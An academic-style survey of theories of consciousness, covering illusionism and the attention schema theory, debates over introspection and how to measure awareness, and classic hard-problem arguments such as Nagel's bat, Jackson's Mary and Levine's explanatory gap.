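In the example of the hot pan, illusionists accept that the damage signals, the distress, the urge to cool the hand, the person's introspective awareness of the state and the sincere report "that hurt" are all real. They deny only that the state has a felt quality of the kind people take it to have. Frankish (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, complains that critics still take illusionists to be denying consciousness itself.

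Frankish is an entity eliminativist about phenomenal properties, but he keeps everyday talk about how things feel. A theatregoer can sensibly say that King Lear's anguish was heart-breaking without describing anyone's real anguish or the actor's gestures. Frankish thinks that talk of felt qualities works in a similar way, although he suggests that scientists might be wiser to abandon it.

Many reductionists hold a milder view, which Frankish calls weak illusionism. They say that felt qualities are real physical properties, and that people are wrong only in thinking them private, intrinsic or beyond description. Frankish doubts that this position is stable. He asks what would make a property without those features felt, rather than merely judged to be felt. A reductionist can answer that light is real even though people had many false beliefs about it, and that the same may be true of felt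 qualities.

One argument for the stronger view is that people's beliefs about their experiences are no evidence of felt qualities. If weather balloons and tricks of the light explain every report of a flying saucer, the reports are no evidence of flying saucers. Many philosophers who think felt qualities are non-physical also accept that physical causes fully explain what people say and believe about their experiences. On their assumptions, people would hold those beliefs whether or not the qualities existed. David Chalmers, the most prominent defender of the hard problem, acknowledges the force of this argument but rejects its conclusion. The argument does not threaten reductionists in the same way, because they think felt qualities are among the physical causes of the reports.

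### Reports as data

Dennett proposed a method, called heterophenomenology, for studying experience without deciding in advance whether felt qualities exist. To illustrate it, he imagined anthropologists visiting a people who believe in a forest god called Feenoman. The anthropologists record everything the believers say about Feenoman, treat the result as an accurate account of the god as the believers conceive him, and stay neutral about what lies behind the belief. Likewise, when a person describes feeling a prick followed by a burn, the scientist records this as how things seem to that person and then looks for whatever in the brain explains the report. The person has authority over the description, much as a novelist does over a story, but the description may be wrong about what is happening in the brain.

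Dennett's method differs from Watson's behaviourism because the scientist collects introspective reports and takes them seriously. Realists object that the method leaves out the most important data. They think science has to explain the pain itself, and the report is only evidence of it. Chalmers says that people are directly acquainted with their experiences. Frankish replies that people must represent a pain before they can talk or think about it, and representations can be mistaken, so acquaintance could not make anything they say certain. In *Not Disillusioned* (2016), he adds that insisting that phenomenality is part of the data assumes the point in dispute.

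Both sides can agree that the reports need explaining. In 2018 Chalmers described the meta-problem of consciousness, which is to explain why people think there is a hard problem. People tend to feel that consciousness is hard to explain, that it isn't physical, that it gives them special first-person knowledge and that it makes life worth living. These convictions affect what people say and do, so scientists can look for their causes with ordinary methods. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025), for example, traces the sense of mystery to an inflated expectation that other people, or we ourselves, could understand us perfectly. Illusionists hope that an answer to the meta-problem will leave nothing about consciousness to explain. But a true belief can also have traceable causes, so a realist could accept the same answer and still believe in the hard problem.

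### A model of attention

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano has proposed the most detailed mechanism for the illusion, the attention schema theory. In this theory, attention is a process in which signals in the brain compete, and the winners grow stronger and have more influence on what the person thinks and does. Graziano argues that the brain needs a model of this process to control it. The brain has a similar model of the body. People with their eyes closed usually know where their arm is, although they cannot sense its individual muscles and blood vessels, because the brain keeps a simplified model of the arm that is good enough for guiding movement.

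Graziano (2024), in *Illusionism Big and Small*, explains the theory with a man called Bob looking at an apple. Bob's visual system builds a model of the apple, and information from that model reaches the networks for thought and speech, so he can say that there is a red apple in front of him. His brain also builds a model of his attention to the apple. This model leaves out the neurons and their competing signals, because these details don't help to steer attention. It represents attention only as something without physical parts that vividly takes hold of the apple and lets Bob act on it. When information from this model reaches the same networks, Bob describes his attention as the model represents it, by saying that he has a subjective experience of the apple.

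Graziano argues that rival theories try to explain how neurons produce a feeling but seldom explain how the feeling then affects neurons so that the person can talk about it. People can't report everything that happens in their brains. Blood flows through the brain in complex patterns, for example, but nobody can describe their own by introspection, because the brain has no accessible model of them. Graziano concludes that the only alternatives are illusionism and magic. This conclusion is too hasty, because if a feeling is itself a neural process, as reductionists think, it can affect other neurons in the ordinary way. But Graziano is right that people could report the feeling only if the brain represented it, and the representation might be inaccurate.

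Graziano also distinguishes hard illusionism from a subtler kind. A hard illusionist holds that the brain's model of consciousness represents nothing real and that people may learn it from their culture. Graziano finds this unlikely, because nearly everyone seems to have the model and evolution would probably not have favoured one that used substantial resources to represent nothing. On the subtler view, the model is a caricature of something real. His own candidate is attention, but he also considers the integration of information in the brain and the global workspace, a network that makes selected information available to many brain systems. He suspects that all three are aspects of a single process.

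Graziano's distinction differs from Frankish's distinction between strong and weak illusionism. Frankish also thinks that introspection misrepresents something real, and a caricature of attention could represent something with no felt quality at all. A subtle illusionist in Graziano's sense can therefore be a strong illusionist in Frankish's.

### Attention without awareness

Attention and reported awareness usually occur together. People who say they did not notice a road sign were almost certainly not attending to it. But experimenters can separate the two, since a stimulus that a person is unaware of may still attract attention. The theory predicts that the person should then be worse at controlling that attention, because the brain's model of it is inadequate.

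Thorat and Chopra (2026) review the evidence in *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*, including a 1997 experiment by Peter McCormick. A cue appeared on one side of a display, and participants knew that the target would usually appear on the opposite side. When they reported seeing the cue, they identified targets faster on the opposite side, as expected if they were using the rule. When they did not see it, they were faster on the cue's side, because the cue had attracted their attention and they had failed to redirect it.

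In 2006, Tsushima and colleagues found that weak motion can distract people more than stronger motion. Participants had to pick out two digits from a rapid stream of letters while irrelevant dots moved in the background. The experimenters varied the percentage of dots that moved in the same direction. Participants did fairly well at 0 and 20 per cent, but much worse at 5 per cent. At 5 per cent the shared motion was too weak for them to tell its direction, and in an earlier study by the same group, people had not noticed motion of that strength. When the experimenters reduced the contrast of the dots, participants needed a higher percentage to tell the direction, and the percentage that distracted them most rose too. Brain scans suggested a possible reason, because activity in the visual areas that respond to motion peaked at around 5 per cent, while part of the prefrontal cortex that may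 suppress distractions became more active only when the motion was stronger.

In 2015 Zhicheng Lin and Scott Murray repeatedly flashed a cue in one place. Invisible cues kept speeding up responses there, but visible ones did not. When the cues stopped, people who had seen them were biased against that place, as if they had learned to suppress it. However, the visible and invisible cues differed physically, and some participants in the invisible condition may have been slightly aware of the cues.

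Thorat and Chopra conclude that awareness is associated with better control of attention, but warn against treating awareness as the cause. McCormick did not measure how much information participants' brains had about the unseen cues. With both the cues and the dots, a stronger signal might make people aware of the stimulus and, separately, engage control processes.

Computer simulations give some support to the idea that a model of attention is useful. In 2024 Piefke and colleagues found that an artificial network developed a representation of its own attention when tracking that attention helped to control it, and that the representation did not have to be exact. These simulations do not test the other half of the theory, that the same model leads people to say they have experiences. Researchers could test the theory more strongly by disrupting the model in people and checking whether both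 their control of attention and their claims to be aware changed.

Chalmers and the philosopher François Kammerer have a different objection. A simplified model could explain why people describe their awareness incompletely, but it's less clear why it would make awareness seem impossible to explain physically. The brain's model of the arm is also simplified, yet people don't think their arms are nonphysical. Graziano could reply that people can look at their arms and correct the impression, whereas they have no other way to observe their own attention. That may explain why the mistake persists, but not why the brain makes this particular mistake. As Thorat and Chopra point out, the theory also does little to explain why a bodily state *hurts*. Bob's model of attention could lead him to claim awareness of an apple or of a burn, though the two experiences are very different.

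### Can something merely seem to hurt?

Every illusionist faces what Frankish calls the illusion problem, which is to explain why experiences seem so vividly to have felt qualities without using any felt qualities in the explanation. Many critics think this is impossible. A straight stick can look bent in water, but they argue that a burn that seems to hurt does hurt. John Searle said that in consciousness "the existence of the appearance is the reality", a thesis that Beghetto calls "No-Gap" in *The Realist Dilemma*. If it is true, illusionists assume what they deny, because the illusion of pain would be a pain. Balog (2023), in *The Abolition of Phenomena*, likewise argues on a priori grounds that strong illusionism is false.

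Frankish replies that "seems" has two meanings. In one, seeming to be in pain means having an experience that feels just like pain, which involves a real feeling. Illusionists use the other meaning, in which the brain represents itself as having a state with a certain felt quality, and that representation can be false. They don't need an inner spectator to watch the illusion, because many brain systems, none of them conscious by itself, can share the work of reacting to the false representation.

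This answers the charge of contradiction, but the illusion problem remains. Jesse Prinz asks why these particular false representations should produce an illusion of experience when others do not. A hypochondriac, for example, can wrongly believe that he has an ulcer without seeming to feel one. Balog also asks where the false representations get their content. People can think of Pegasus because they have ideas of wings and horses, but it is hard to see what simpler ideas could make up the idea of a felt hurt. Frankish suggests that this idea combines an ability to recognise a certain brain state with a mistaken general theory of what such states are. Similarly, a gullible visitor to a séance might point at something real and misdescribe it as "that kind of ectoplasm".

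The suggestion explains how people could have a false idea of pain, but not why a burn seems so vivid. The comparison with *King Lear* does not help, because the play is moving only through the audience's own feelings, which an illusionist also has to explain. Prinz suspects that explaining a vivid illusion of feeling would be about as hard as explaining feeling itself. If so, illusionism would lose much of its appeal.

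### Why the illusion is so hard to believe in

Kammerer is an illusionist who thinks other illusionists have underestimated the problem. In *The illusion of conscious experience* (2019), he compares felt experience with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines appear to have different lengths. People who measure the lines readily accept that the difference is an illusion. Kammerer can even imagine that he is hallucinating his own hands, though he is sure he isn't. But most people cannot make sense of the idea that they merely seem to be having an experience of red. Kammerer calls the problem of explaining this special resistance the illusion meta-problem.

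He distinguishes such an illusion from an ordinary mistake about one's own experience. Suppose a blindfolded student at an initiation expects a razor at his throat, feels an icicle and briefly judges that he is in pain. It's easy to understand how he could mistake a feeling of cold for pain, but much harder to imagine that everything seemed to him exactly as it does in pain while he felt none.

Kammerer's explanation is that people have an innate, largely unconscious theory of mind with a mistaken concept of experience. According to this concept, a thing appears to someone when that person is in the inner state that most resembles it. An experience of a red rose is the inner state that most resembles a red rose being there. The person can be in that state when there is no rose, so hallucinations are easy to imagine. By the same rule, for an *experience* of a red rose to appear to someone,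 the person must be in the inner state that most resembles that experience, which is the experience itself. Under this concept, then, an experience cannot merely appear to exist. On Kammerer's view, no brain state fits the concept, but people cannot help using it. In *House of Mirrors*, Kammerer (2026) defends illusionism at book length and explains the peculiar strength of the illusion with a framework called Meta-Cartesianism.

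If the 2019 explanation is correct, illusionism would seem absurd even if it were true, so its apparent absurdity is poor evidence against it. The explanation is not evidence that illusionism is true, and a realist could accept much of the psychology while insisting that experiences really do reveal themselves in this way. Kammerer offers the theory as a possible explanation and cites no experiments to support it. He notes that philosophers since Aristotle and Epicurus have thought that experiences resemble the things they present, which suggests that the idea comes naturally.

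## The case for dropping the word from the laboratory

Discourse eliminativists want to drop the word "consciousness" from the laboratory, a position a scientist can hold without taking a side on illusionism. *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness* (2014), an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with preventing suffering, grants that consciousness exists but proposes replacing the word with more specific descriptions, such as "globally available" for information that reaches the brain systems behind speech, memory and high-level thought.

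There are three main arguments for dropping the word "consciousness". Behaviourists argued that introspection is unreliable and that psychologists can explain behaviour without inner states. Some present-day researchers argue that no experiment can detect a feeling apart from the report and control that go with it. The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine argues that the accepted measures of consciousness conflict and that there is no way to decide between them.

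### Thoughts without images

In the early twentieth century, many psychologists studied the mind by training people to observe their own experience and describe its parts. They hoped to learn, among other things, whether people can think without images. Someone who decides to turn left at the next corner might picture the corner or silently say "left", but might also seem to decide without any picture, sound or word. Oswald Külpe and his students in Würzburg said that introspection had revealed such thoughts. *Experience and Theory as Determinants of Attitudes toward Mental Representation* recounts that Wilhelm Wundt in Leipzig and Edward Titchener at Cornell both disputed the claim, though on different grounds. The psychologist James Angell noted in *Imageless Thought* (1911) that the answer also mattered for theories of action, since some held that a "pure thought" could start a voluntary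 movement with no sensation or image before it.

Each side relied on what its own observers said about themselves. Irvine and Sprevak explain that psychologists came to see the dispute as impossible to resolve because nobody could impartially compare the evidence from disagreeing observers. Watson blamed the method. When physicists cannot reproduce a result, he wrote, they suspect the apparatus or the chemicals, but psychologists told one another that their introspection was "untrained". They faulted observers who failed to find between three and nine degrees of clearness in attention, and also those who found a feeling reasonably clear, because feelings were never supposed to be clear. Watson predicted that unless psychologists gave up introspection, they would still be arguing in two hundred years about whether sounds have the quality of "extension".

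The psychologist Russell Hurlburt has since questioned the usual history. He prompts people at random moments to describe what was in their minds, and some report definite thoughts without words or images, which he calls unsymbolized thinking. According to The Brains Blog's *Imageless Thought* (2006), Hurlburt returned to the old dispute because he did not want critics to dismiss his findings as mere introspection. *A Comment to Suspend the Introspection Controversy*, a chapter in one of his books, argues that the original observers did agree about imageless thought. If so, theorists were disagreeing about how to interpret similar reports. Hurlburt has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but if it is right, it removes the best-known example of introspection leading to deadlock.

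Psychologists face a similar disagreement today. Mckilliam (2025), in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, says that when he imagines his house he has an experience like faint seeing, and most people he asks say the same. Others report no visual experience at all. One group may be wrong about itself, or people's minds may differ. Either explanation could also apply to the observers in Würzburg and Cornell.

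The imageless-thought dispute is therefore good evidence against asking trained observers to divide a fleeting experience into its elements, but much weaker evidence against asking people whether they saw a flash of light. Even Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher who doubts much of what people say about their experience, grants that some aspects of vision are "so obvious it would be difficult to go wrong about them".

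### Skinner's glass of water

Skinner thought psychologists could ignore inner states even if introspection revealed them correctly. In "Why Organisms Behave", a chapter of his 1953 book *Science and Human Behavior*, he considers someone drinking a glass of water. An outside event, such as a day without water, causes an inner condition, thirst, which causes the drinking. A psychologist who infers the thirst from the drinking, and then explains the drinking by the thirst, has explained nothing. One who infers the thirst from the day without water still needs to know about that day. And if the lack of water reliably produces thirst, and thirst reliably produces drinking, then the lack of water reliably produces drinking. Psychologists can study that relation directly and leave out thirst.

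Skinner made this argument when, as he wrote, nobody could directly alter neural processes at the right moment in an animal's behaviour. Newsome and colleagues later did so when they biased monkeys' choices with a current in area MT. The argument also assumes that outside conditions determine the inner one. But when people are shown the same faint stimulus repeatedly, they sometimes see it and sometimes miss it. Biyu He (2023), in *Towards a pluralistic neurobiological understanding of consciousness*, cites evidence that spontaneous changes in brain activity affect whether they see it. An experimenter who knows the state of the brain can therefore predict what people will see better than from the stimulus alone. Skinner granted that independent information about the inner condition would be preferable, because the condition exists now, while its outside causes may lie far in the past.

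Anyone who wants functional accounts to replace talk of consciousness can't use Skinner's argument either. If consciousness is an unnecessary link between the environment and behavior, then so are the other inner states that functional accounts rely on, such as hunger, the belief that it is raining and the running total in the moving-dots task.

### Feelings that nobody can report

Many neuroscientists accept inner states but doubt that they can study phenomenal consciousness in its own right. They learn that a person has seen a shape because the person says so, presses a button or uses the information in some other way. These are all signs of access consciousness, and they would also be signs of phenomenal consciousness if the two always occurred together. But Block thinks that people may have experiences they cannot access, and it is hard to see how an experiment could confirm this. In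 2006 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues wrote that whether participants have such experiences "does not seem to be, at this stage, a scientifically addressable question".

Block and the neuroscientist Victor Lamme have proposed an indirect test for experience without access. Researchers would first find a marker, such as a pattern of neural activity, that is present when people clearly have an experience and can report it. If the marker also appeared when people reported nothing, that would be evidence of experience without access. Irvine and Sprevak object that the marker might also accompany unconscious processing, or that the person might have had a partial experience with partial access to it. Ruling out these possibilities directly would require detecting the experience without relying on the marker, which nobody knows how to do.

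Some researchers conclude that it is safest to stop talking about phenomenal consciousness and study only access. But the difficulty concerns only the hypothesis that there are experiences nobody can access. Scientists can set that hypothesis aside and still discuss the experiences people report. Indirect evidence is also common in science. Geologists have never sampled the Earth's core, but they infer its properties from how earthquake waves travel through it.

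Psychologists who never mentioned feelings would also struggle to explain why people seek out a favourite dish or avoid a punch in the kidneys. Irvine and Sprevak suggest that they could refer instead to people's *judgements* about their feelings, as Dennett's heterophenomenology does. That is possible, but psychologists who collected and explained such judgements would still be studying consciousness.

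### Two ways to measure seeing

Irvine's own argument, in *Consciousness as a Scientific Concept* (2012), applies even to experiences that people can report. It begins with how experimenters decide whether someone saw something. *Calibration in Consciousness Science* (Michel, 2023) describes a typical experiment, in which a shape flashes on a screen and another image quickly follows to make the shape hard to see. The participant presses one button to say whether the shape was a square or a diamond and another to say whether they saw it or guessed, and does this about two thousand times. Objective measures of consciousness use the first answer, and subjective measures use the second.

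Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made under uncertainty, shows how the two can conflict. Suppose that looking at the screen produces an internal signal whose strength varies from trial to trial. When the screen is blank, the signal averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1. When there is a faint target, it has the same spread but averages *d′*, the observer's sensitivity. The observer says "seen" only if the signal exceeds some criterion. Take an observer with a sensitivity of 1 and a strict criterion of 1.5, and let Φ(*z*) be the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z* standard deviations above its mean:

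- probability of saying "seen" when there is a target = 1 − Φ(1.5 − 1) ≈ 0.31
- probability of saying "seen" when the screen is blank = 1 − Φ(1.5) ≈ 0.07

In a forced-choice test, the target appears in one of two places and the observer must pick one. The best strategy is to pick the place with the stronger signal. The difference between the two signals averages 1, and its standard deviation is √2, because the variances add. The observer is right whenever this difference is above zero:

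- probability of a correct choice = Φ(*d′*/√2) = Φ(0.71) ≈ 0.76

The subjective measure classes more than two-thirds of the targets as unseen by this observer. But guessing would give only 50 per cent correct in the forced choice, so an objective measure classes the observer as conscious of some of these targets.

The subjective result also depends on how cautious the observer is. If the experimenter offers a large reward for reporting a real target and a small penalty for reporting one that isn't there, the observer may lower the criterion to 0.5. The signals stay the same, but the number of targets "seen" more than doubles:

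| | Criterion of 1.5 | Criterion of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Says "seen" when there is a target | 31% | 69% |
| Says "seen" when the screen is blank | 7% | 31% |
| Correct in the forced choice | 76% | 76% |

Researchers often combine the two kinds of answer. One rule, the guessing criterion, treats better-than-chance choices on trials that people call guesses as evidence of unconscious perception. Suppose the cautious observer does the forced-choice test and says "seen" only when the stronger of the two signals exceeds 1.5. The observer will report seeing nothing on about 65 per cent of trials, but will choose correctly on 71 per cent of those. The guessing criterion would count this as evidence of unconscious perception. Yet the calculation assumes only two signals and a cut-off, so the percentages would be the same whether the correct choices came from unconscious processing or from faint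 glimpses that a cautious person does not count as seeing.

### Irvine's replacement vocabulary

Irvine thinks no measure is good enough to settle such conflicts. Objective measures give stable results that do not depend on the observer's caution, but they count blindsight patients as conscious of things those patients insist they cannot see. Subjective measures follow what people say about their experience, but the results change with how the experimenter asks. Kozuch (2013), in a review of Irvine's book, explains that training doesn't solve the problem on Irvine's view because it only gives people different biases. If introspection is the only way to find out about conscious experience, Irvine wrote in 2012, "there is no clear way of establishing when introspective errors are made". *Developing Dark Pessimism Towards the Justificatory Role of Introspective Reports* (2019) extends her argument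 and argues that such reports must meet at least a minimal definition of measurement before they can justify scientific claims about consciousness.

The choice of measure also affects where neuroscientists think consciousness occurs in the brain. They typically look for neural activity that is present when a person counts as conscious by their measure and absent when the person does not. Liberal measures tend to pick out early sensory activity, while stricter ones pick out later activity related to attention. Two laboratories can therefore disagree about the neural basis of consciousness only because they classified the trials differently. Researchers could all agree on one measure, but they would then be stipulating what consciousness is, which they had set out to discover.

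Irvine proposes that researchers name what they measured, such as forced-choice performance, confidence or free report, and look for the mechanism behind each. They would then say that the cautious observer had a forced-choice accuracy of 76 per cent and reported 31 per cent of targets. The two figures are consistent, and nobody has to say how many targets the observer was conscious of. Irvine thinks that also calling these abilities subtypes of consciousness would be "of little practical or explanatory benefit".

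Another part of her case is less convincing. Many researchers look for a stage of neural processing with the same content as conscious experience. Irvine argues that they will never find one, because experience seems unified and consistent, while the brain processes a scene in several streams that overlap and sometimes contradict one another. Kozuch replies that not everything the brain represents has to be conscious, so a consistent subset of those streams could still match what the person experiences.

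### One word for several mechanisms

Irvine also claims that the mechanisms behind the different measures have too little in common to form a single scientific category. In 1990, Crick and Koch had chosen to start with vision partly because they thought all forms of consciousness would use rather similar mechanisms, but Irvine gives evidence that mechanisms vary even within vision. In one brain-imaging study, people looked at ambiguous pictures, such as the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations, and at unambiguous versions of them. Researchers could tell what people perceived from activity in early visual cortex in both cases, but from activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex only when the picture was ambiguous.

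The timing varies too. People typically take about 300 milliseconds to respond to a clear picture that they recognise, but about 800 to recognise a degraded black-and-white version that makes sense to them only because they have seen the original. During the extra time, signals pass back and forth between distant parts of the brain.

Other kinds of awareness differ further. Signals for smell can reach the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, without going through the thalamus, which relays signals for the other senses, and damage there to the orbitofrontal cortex can abolish conscious smell. The sense of being in control of a movement seems to depend on comparing the feedback the brain predicted with the feedback it received. He doubts that ordinary seeing involves such precise predictions.

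Some of this variety may come from the work of identifying a difficult picture, while a common mechanism makes the result conscious. He allows that conscious perception may have a constant neural signature that standard methods of analysis have missed. She also keeps the word "consciousness". She wants researchers to study seeing, emotion, memory and the will separately, and then check whether they share any principles. In her joint determinant theory, different parts of the cortex contribute to different aspects of a single integrated experience.

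The neuroscientists Adrian Owen and Melvyn Goodale are much harsher about existing theories. In *Have Grand Theories of Consciousness Earned Their Keep?*, published in *Neuron* in October 2026, they conclude that the theories have not. *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* (Highfield, 2026) describes one of their examples, a large project that tested the global workspace theory against integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with how richly a system's parts are connected. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on experiments that could count against them. The results challenged predictions on both sides but left both theories largely intact. Owen and Goodale complain that the central claims of such theories are often "too vague, too flexible, or too metaphysical to fail decisively".

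People use "consciousness" to mean being awake, being aware of their surroundings or having a sense of self, and this ambiguity is part of the problem. Owen and Goodale object to theories that go beyond the evidence and want better data from which to build new ones, but they do not ask scientists to drop the word. In their main example of useful research, Owen scanned the brains of patients who seemed unaware to find out whether scans could reveal awareness that bedside tests miss. That question would be difficult to ask without some concept of awareness.

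### What happened to temperature

Scientists have often started with a vague word and a poor measure, and improved both by using them. Early investigators trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot or cold, but later they came to trust thermometers more than their own skin. Lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has just been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold, while a thermometer shows that the water's temperature is uniform. Physicists also kept the words "heat" and "temperature" after learning to separate the two, which the Florentine experimenters had confused.

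Michel thinks consciousness researchers can calibrate their measures in a similar way. He rejects Irvine's premise that introspection is the only source of evidence. People who can respond meaningfully to a stimulus are more likely to be conscious of it than people who cannot, so forced-choice performance is evidence too. Researchers can use either measure to find errors in the other, even if both are fallible. If two very different procedures regularly agree, the best explanation is that both detect the same thing. If they disagree, at least one is inaccurate. In *The Mismeasure of Consciousness*, Michel acknowledges that researchers do not yet know whether their awareness scales measure what they are meant to, but points out that most measures go through such a stage.

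Mckilliam agrees that calibration is possible but thinks the comparison with thermometers is too simple. A bucket of water is not both hot and cold, so if it feels hot to one hand and cold to the other, at least one of those sensations is misleading. But a person may see a faint flash on one trial and miss it on the next, so conflicting reports do not show that anyone has made a mistake. It is also plausible that researchers trust objective measures only because they have noticed in themselves that being conscious of something goes with being able to respond to it. If that trust depends on introspection, it is unclear how researchers could use the measures to overrule introspection.

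Mckilliam proposes looking for a natural kind, such as gold, which is a grouping that exists in nature whatever people call it. Researchers would start with cases where reports, behaviour and brain activity agree, and work out what best explains the agreement. They would then use that explanation to judge disputed cases, revising it whenever it worked badly. Suppose a certain pattern of brain activity occurs when the cautious observer confidently reports a target, and explains why the observer can describe and remember it. If the same pattern appeared on many of the trials the observer called guesses, the criterion was probably too strict. If the pattern was absent and the choices were still accurate, unconscious perception would be the better explanation.

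Irvine could object, as she and Sprevak do to Block, that the pattern might also accompany unconscious processing. No single experiment could rule this out, but a pattern that explained many separate findings would be harder to dismiss than one that researchers had chosen for a single purpose. Irvine's vocabulary would make such work difficult. If "forced-choice performance" and "free report" name only separate phenomena, their results cannot conflict, and researchers have nothing to calibrate. By the same reasoning, a mercury thermometer and a gas thermometer would measure two different quantities.

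Calibration will succeed only if the measures track something in common, and the evidence that He reviews gives reason to doubt that they do. Irvine's is therefore the only one of the three arguments that survives, though it supports less than she concludes. Researchers should say which measure they used and not assume that results from different measures concern the same thing. Whether they should also give up the word depends on whether the measures converge as they improve. Even if the measures turn out to track several mechanisms, scientists could keep "consciousness" as a general heading, as they kept "memory" after the case of H.M., and use more exact terms in their explanations.

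## Arguments that experience escapes functional description

Chalmers (2002) argues in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* that even if researchers calibrated their measures and could tell exactly when a person is in pain, they would still face the hard problem of explaining why brain processes come with any experience at all. He contrasts it with "easy" problems, such as how the brain tells stimuli apart, controls movement or produces a report. These may take decades to solve, but researchers know what an answer would look like, because solving each one means explaining how the brain performs some function. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 62 per cent said the hard problem is genuine and 30 per cent said it does not exist.

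### The bat's point of view

Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, held that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Most bats perceive their surroundings by shrieking and detecting the echoes. A person can try to imagine hanging upside down in an attic all day and catching insects by mouth at dusk, but this shows only what it would be like for a *person* to behave as a bat does. Nagel wanted to know what it is like for the bat. His argument runs roughly as follows:

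1. Only someone who can take up a bat's point of view can fully understand what its experience is like.
2. People can understand an objective account of the bat, whether physical or functional, without taking up its point of view.
3. So an objective account does not convey what the bat's experience is like.

Scientists often explain things without referring to how they appear to people, and Nagel considered whether they could explain experience the same way. A Martian with no sense of sight could understand lightning, because lightning exists apart from how it looks. Physicists can treat its look as an effect on human observers and explain lightning itself separately. But a bat's experience doesn't seem to exist apart from how things seem to the bat, so an explanation that left this out would no longer be about the experience.

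A functionalist can accept all this and deny that it reveals anything about what experience is. Concluding that the bat's experience is more than a functional state requires the further premise that an account leaves out whatever it fails to convey to its readers. That premise is doubtful. A lost visitor cannot learn where she is standing from a city map alone, even if the map is complete. Nagel himself thought that nobody yet understood how physicalism could be true, but he warned that "it would be a mistake to conclude that physicalism must be false".

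Nagel also accepted that experiences cause behaviour and have functional descriptions. He denied only that these descriptions are complete, because a robot that behaved like a person could have the same functional states and experience nothing. Functionalists dispute that such a robot is possible, and Nagel did little to defend the claim.

### What Mary learns

Frank Jackson's 1982 argument concerns facts as well as understanding. He imagines Mary, a neuroscientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning about colour vision from a black-and-white television. She knows everything in completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, and everything about causes and effects that follows from it, "including of course functional roles" (Jackson, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*). Then she leaves the room and sees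 something red.

1. Before leaving the room, Mary knows every physical and functional fact about colour vision.
2. When she first sees red, she learns a new fact about colour vision, which is what it is like to see red.
3. So some facts about colour vision are neither physical nor functional.

An earlier version of the idea dates from 1925, when C. D. Broad imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical powers who knew all about the atoms in ammonia but could not deduce its smell. Chalmers also mentions a real scientist in something like Mary's position, the Norwegian biologist Knut Nordby, who studied the physiology of colour vision although his own retinas had no cones, the cells that colour vision depends on. Nordby's case illustrates the story but cannot test premise 1, because nobody knows all the physical facts.

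David Lewis and others attacked premise 2 with the ability hypothesis. On this view, Mary gains the ability to recognise red by sight, remember it and imagine it, but she gains no new information. Similarly, someone who has read everything about bicycles still has to learn to ride one, but this doesn't mean the books left out a fact. The reply suits functionalists because they can describe abilities in terms of what a person can do.

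Lewis's view that knowing what an experience is like consists in having lasting abilities, such as recognising and imagining it, has trouble with fine shades. A person looking at one particular red on a paint chart knows what it is like to see it, but a minute later may be unable to pick it out from its neighbours or imagine it exactly. The person therefore seems to have the knowledge without the lasting abilities. A defender could point to an ability that the person has only while looking, such as comparing the shade with others in view, but then it is harder to deny that the person also knows something about the shade.

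Jackson later gave up the argument. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he holds that "the redness of our reds can be deduced in principle" from enough information about the physical world, even though it strongly appears that it can't. Mary would then have worked out what red is like before she left the room. Like Lewis, Jackson now denies premise 2, but his claim is bolder, and it leaves philosophers to explain how the deduction would go.

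### Levine's gap

In 1983 Joseph Levine described an "explanatory gap" between the brain and experience. He compared two scientific identities, that heat is the motion of molecules and that pain is the firing of C-fibres:

1. The motion of molecules fully explains heat, because heat is whatever plays a certain causal role, and physicists can show how moving molecules play it.
2. Pain has a causal role too, but how pain feels is something more than that role.
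3. So showing how C-fibres play the role of pain does not explain why their firing feels as it does.

One sign of the gap is that human biology would not settle whether very different creatures feel pain. If aliens had no C-fibres, that alone would not show that burns were painless for them. Levine did not infer that pain is non-physical, and Chalmers counts him among the materialists who accept the gap.

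Materialists of that kind most often say that people have two kinds of concept for one brain state. A neuroscientist can think of the state by its location, chemistry and causes. A person in pain can also think of it as "this feeling", using a concept that comes from having the experience and recognising it. Neither concept contains the other, so reasoning with the first will never lead to the second, and the feeling will always seem to be something extra. These materialists dispute premise 2 by treating the difference between role and feel as a difference between two ways of thinking about one thing. This also explains Mary's surprise, because she learns an old fact in a new way, like someone who knows all about Samuel Clemens and then discovers that he was Mark Twain.

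Chalmers objects that identities in other sciences can be deduced from more basic facts. Given a complete physical description of the world, Mary could deduce that water is H2O by finding out which substance fills the lakes and freezes in winter. She could not deduce that a certain brain state is pain, so materialists have to add that identity as a basic principle. In physics, a principle that can't be deduced from anything more basic is a law of nature, and laws connect different things. Chalmers argues that materialists haven't justified calling their principle an identity instead.

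Defenders of the two-concepts view can answer that pain is an exception because our concept of it is special, so nobody should expect to deduce the feeling of pain from biology. This seems to be a reductionist's best reply. But if it is right, scientists could discover which brain states are which experiences and still never be able to derive the feeling from the biology, the way they derive the properties of water from its molecules. Function would not explain experience in that sense, even if experience were nothing more than a functional state.

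### The comparison with life

Chalmers's most general argument applies to every physical account, including future ones. He uses "structure" to mean how things are arranged in space and time, and "function" to mean the causal role they play in producing behaviour.

1. A physical account can explain only structure and function.
2. An explanation of structure and function is not enough to explain consciousness.
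3. So no physical account can explain consciousness.

Dennett rejects premise 2 and compares Chalmers with the vitalists, who believed in a life force. A vitalist might have insisted that growth, reproduction and metabolism were the easy problems and that life itself was the hard one. Biologists explained those functions, and few people now think life itself still needs a separate explanation. Patricia Churchland makes a similar comparison with heat, and Paul Churchland with light.

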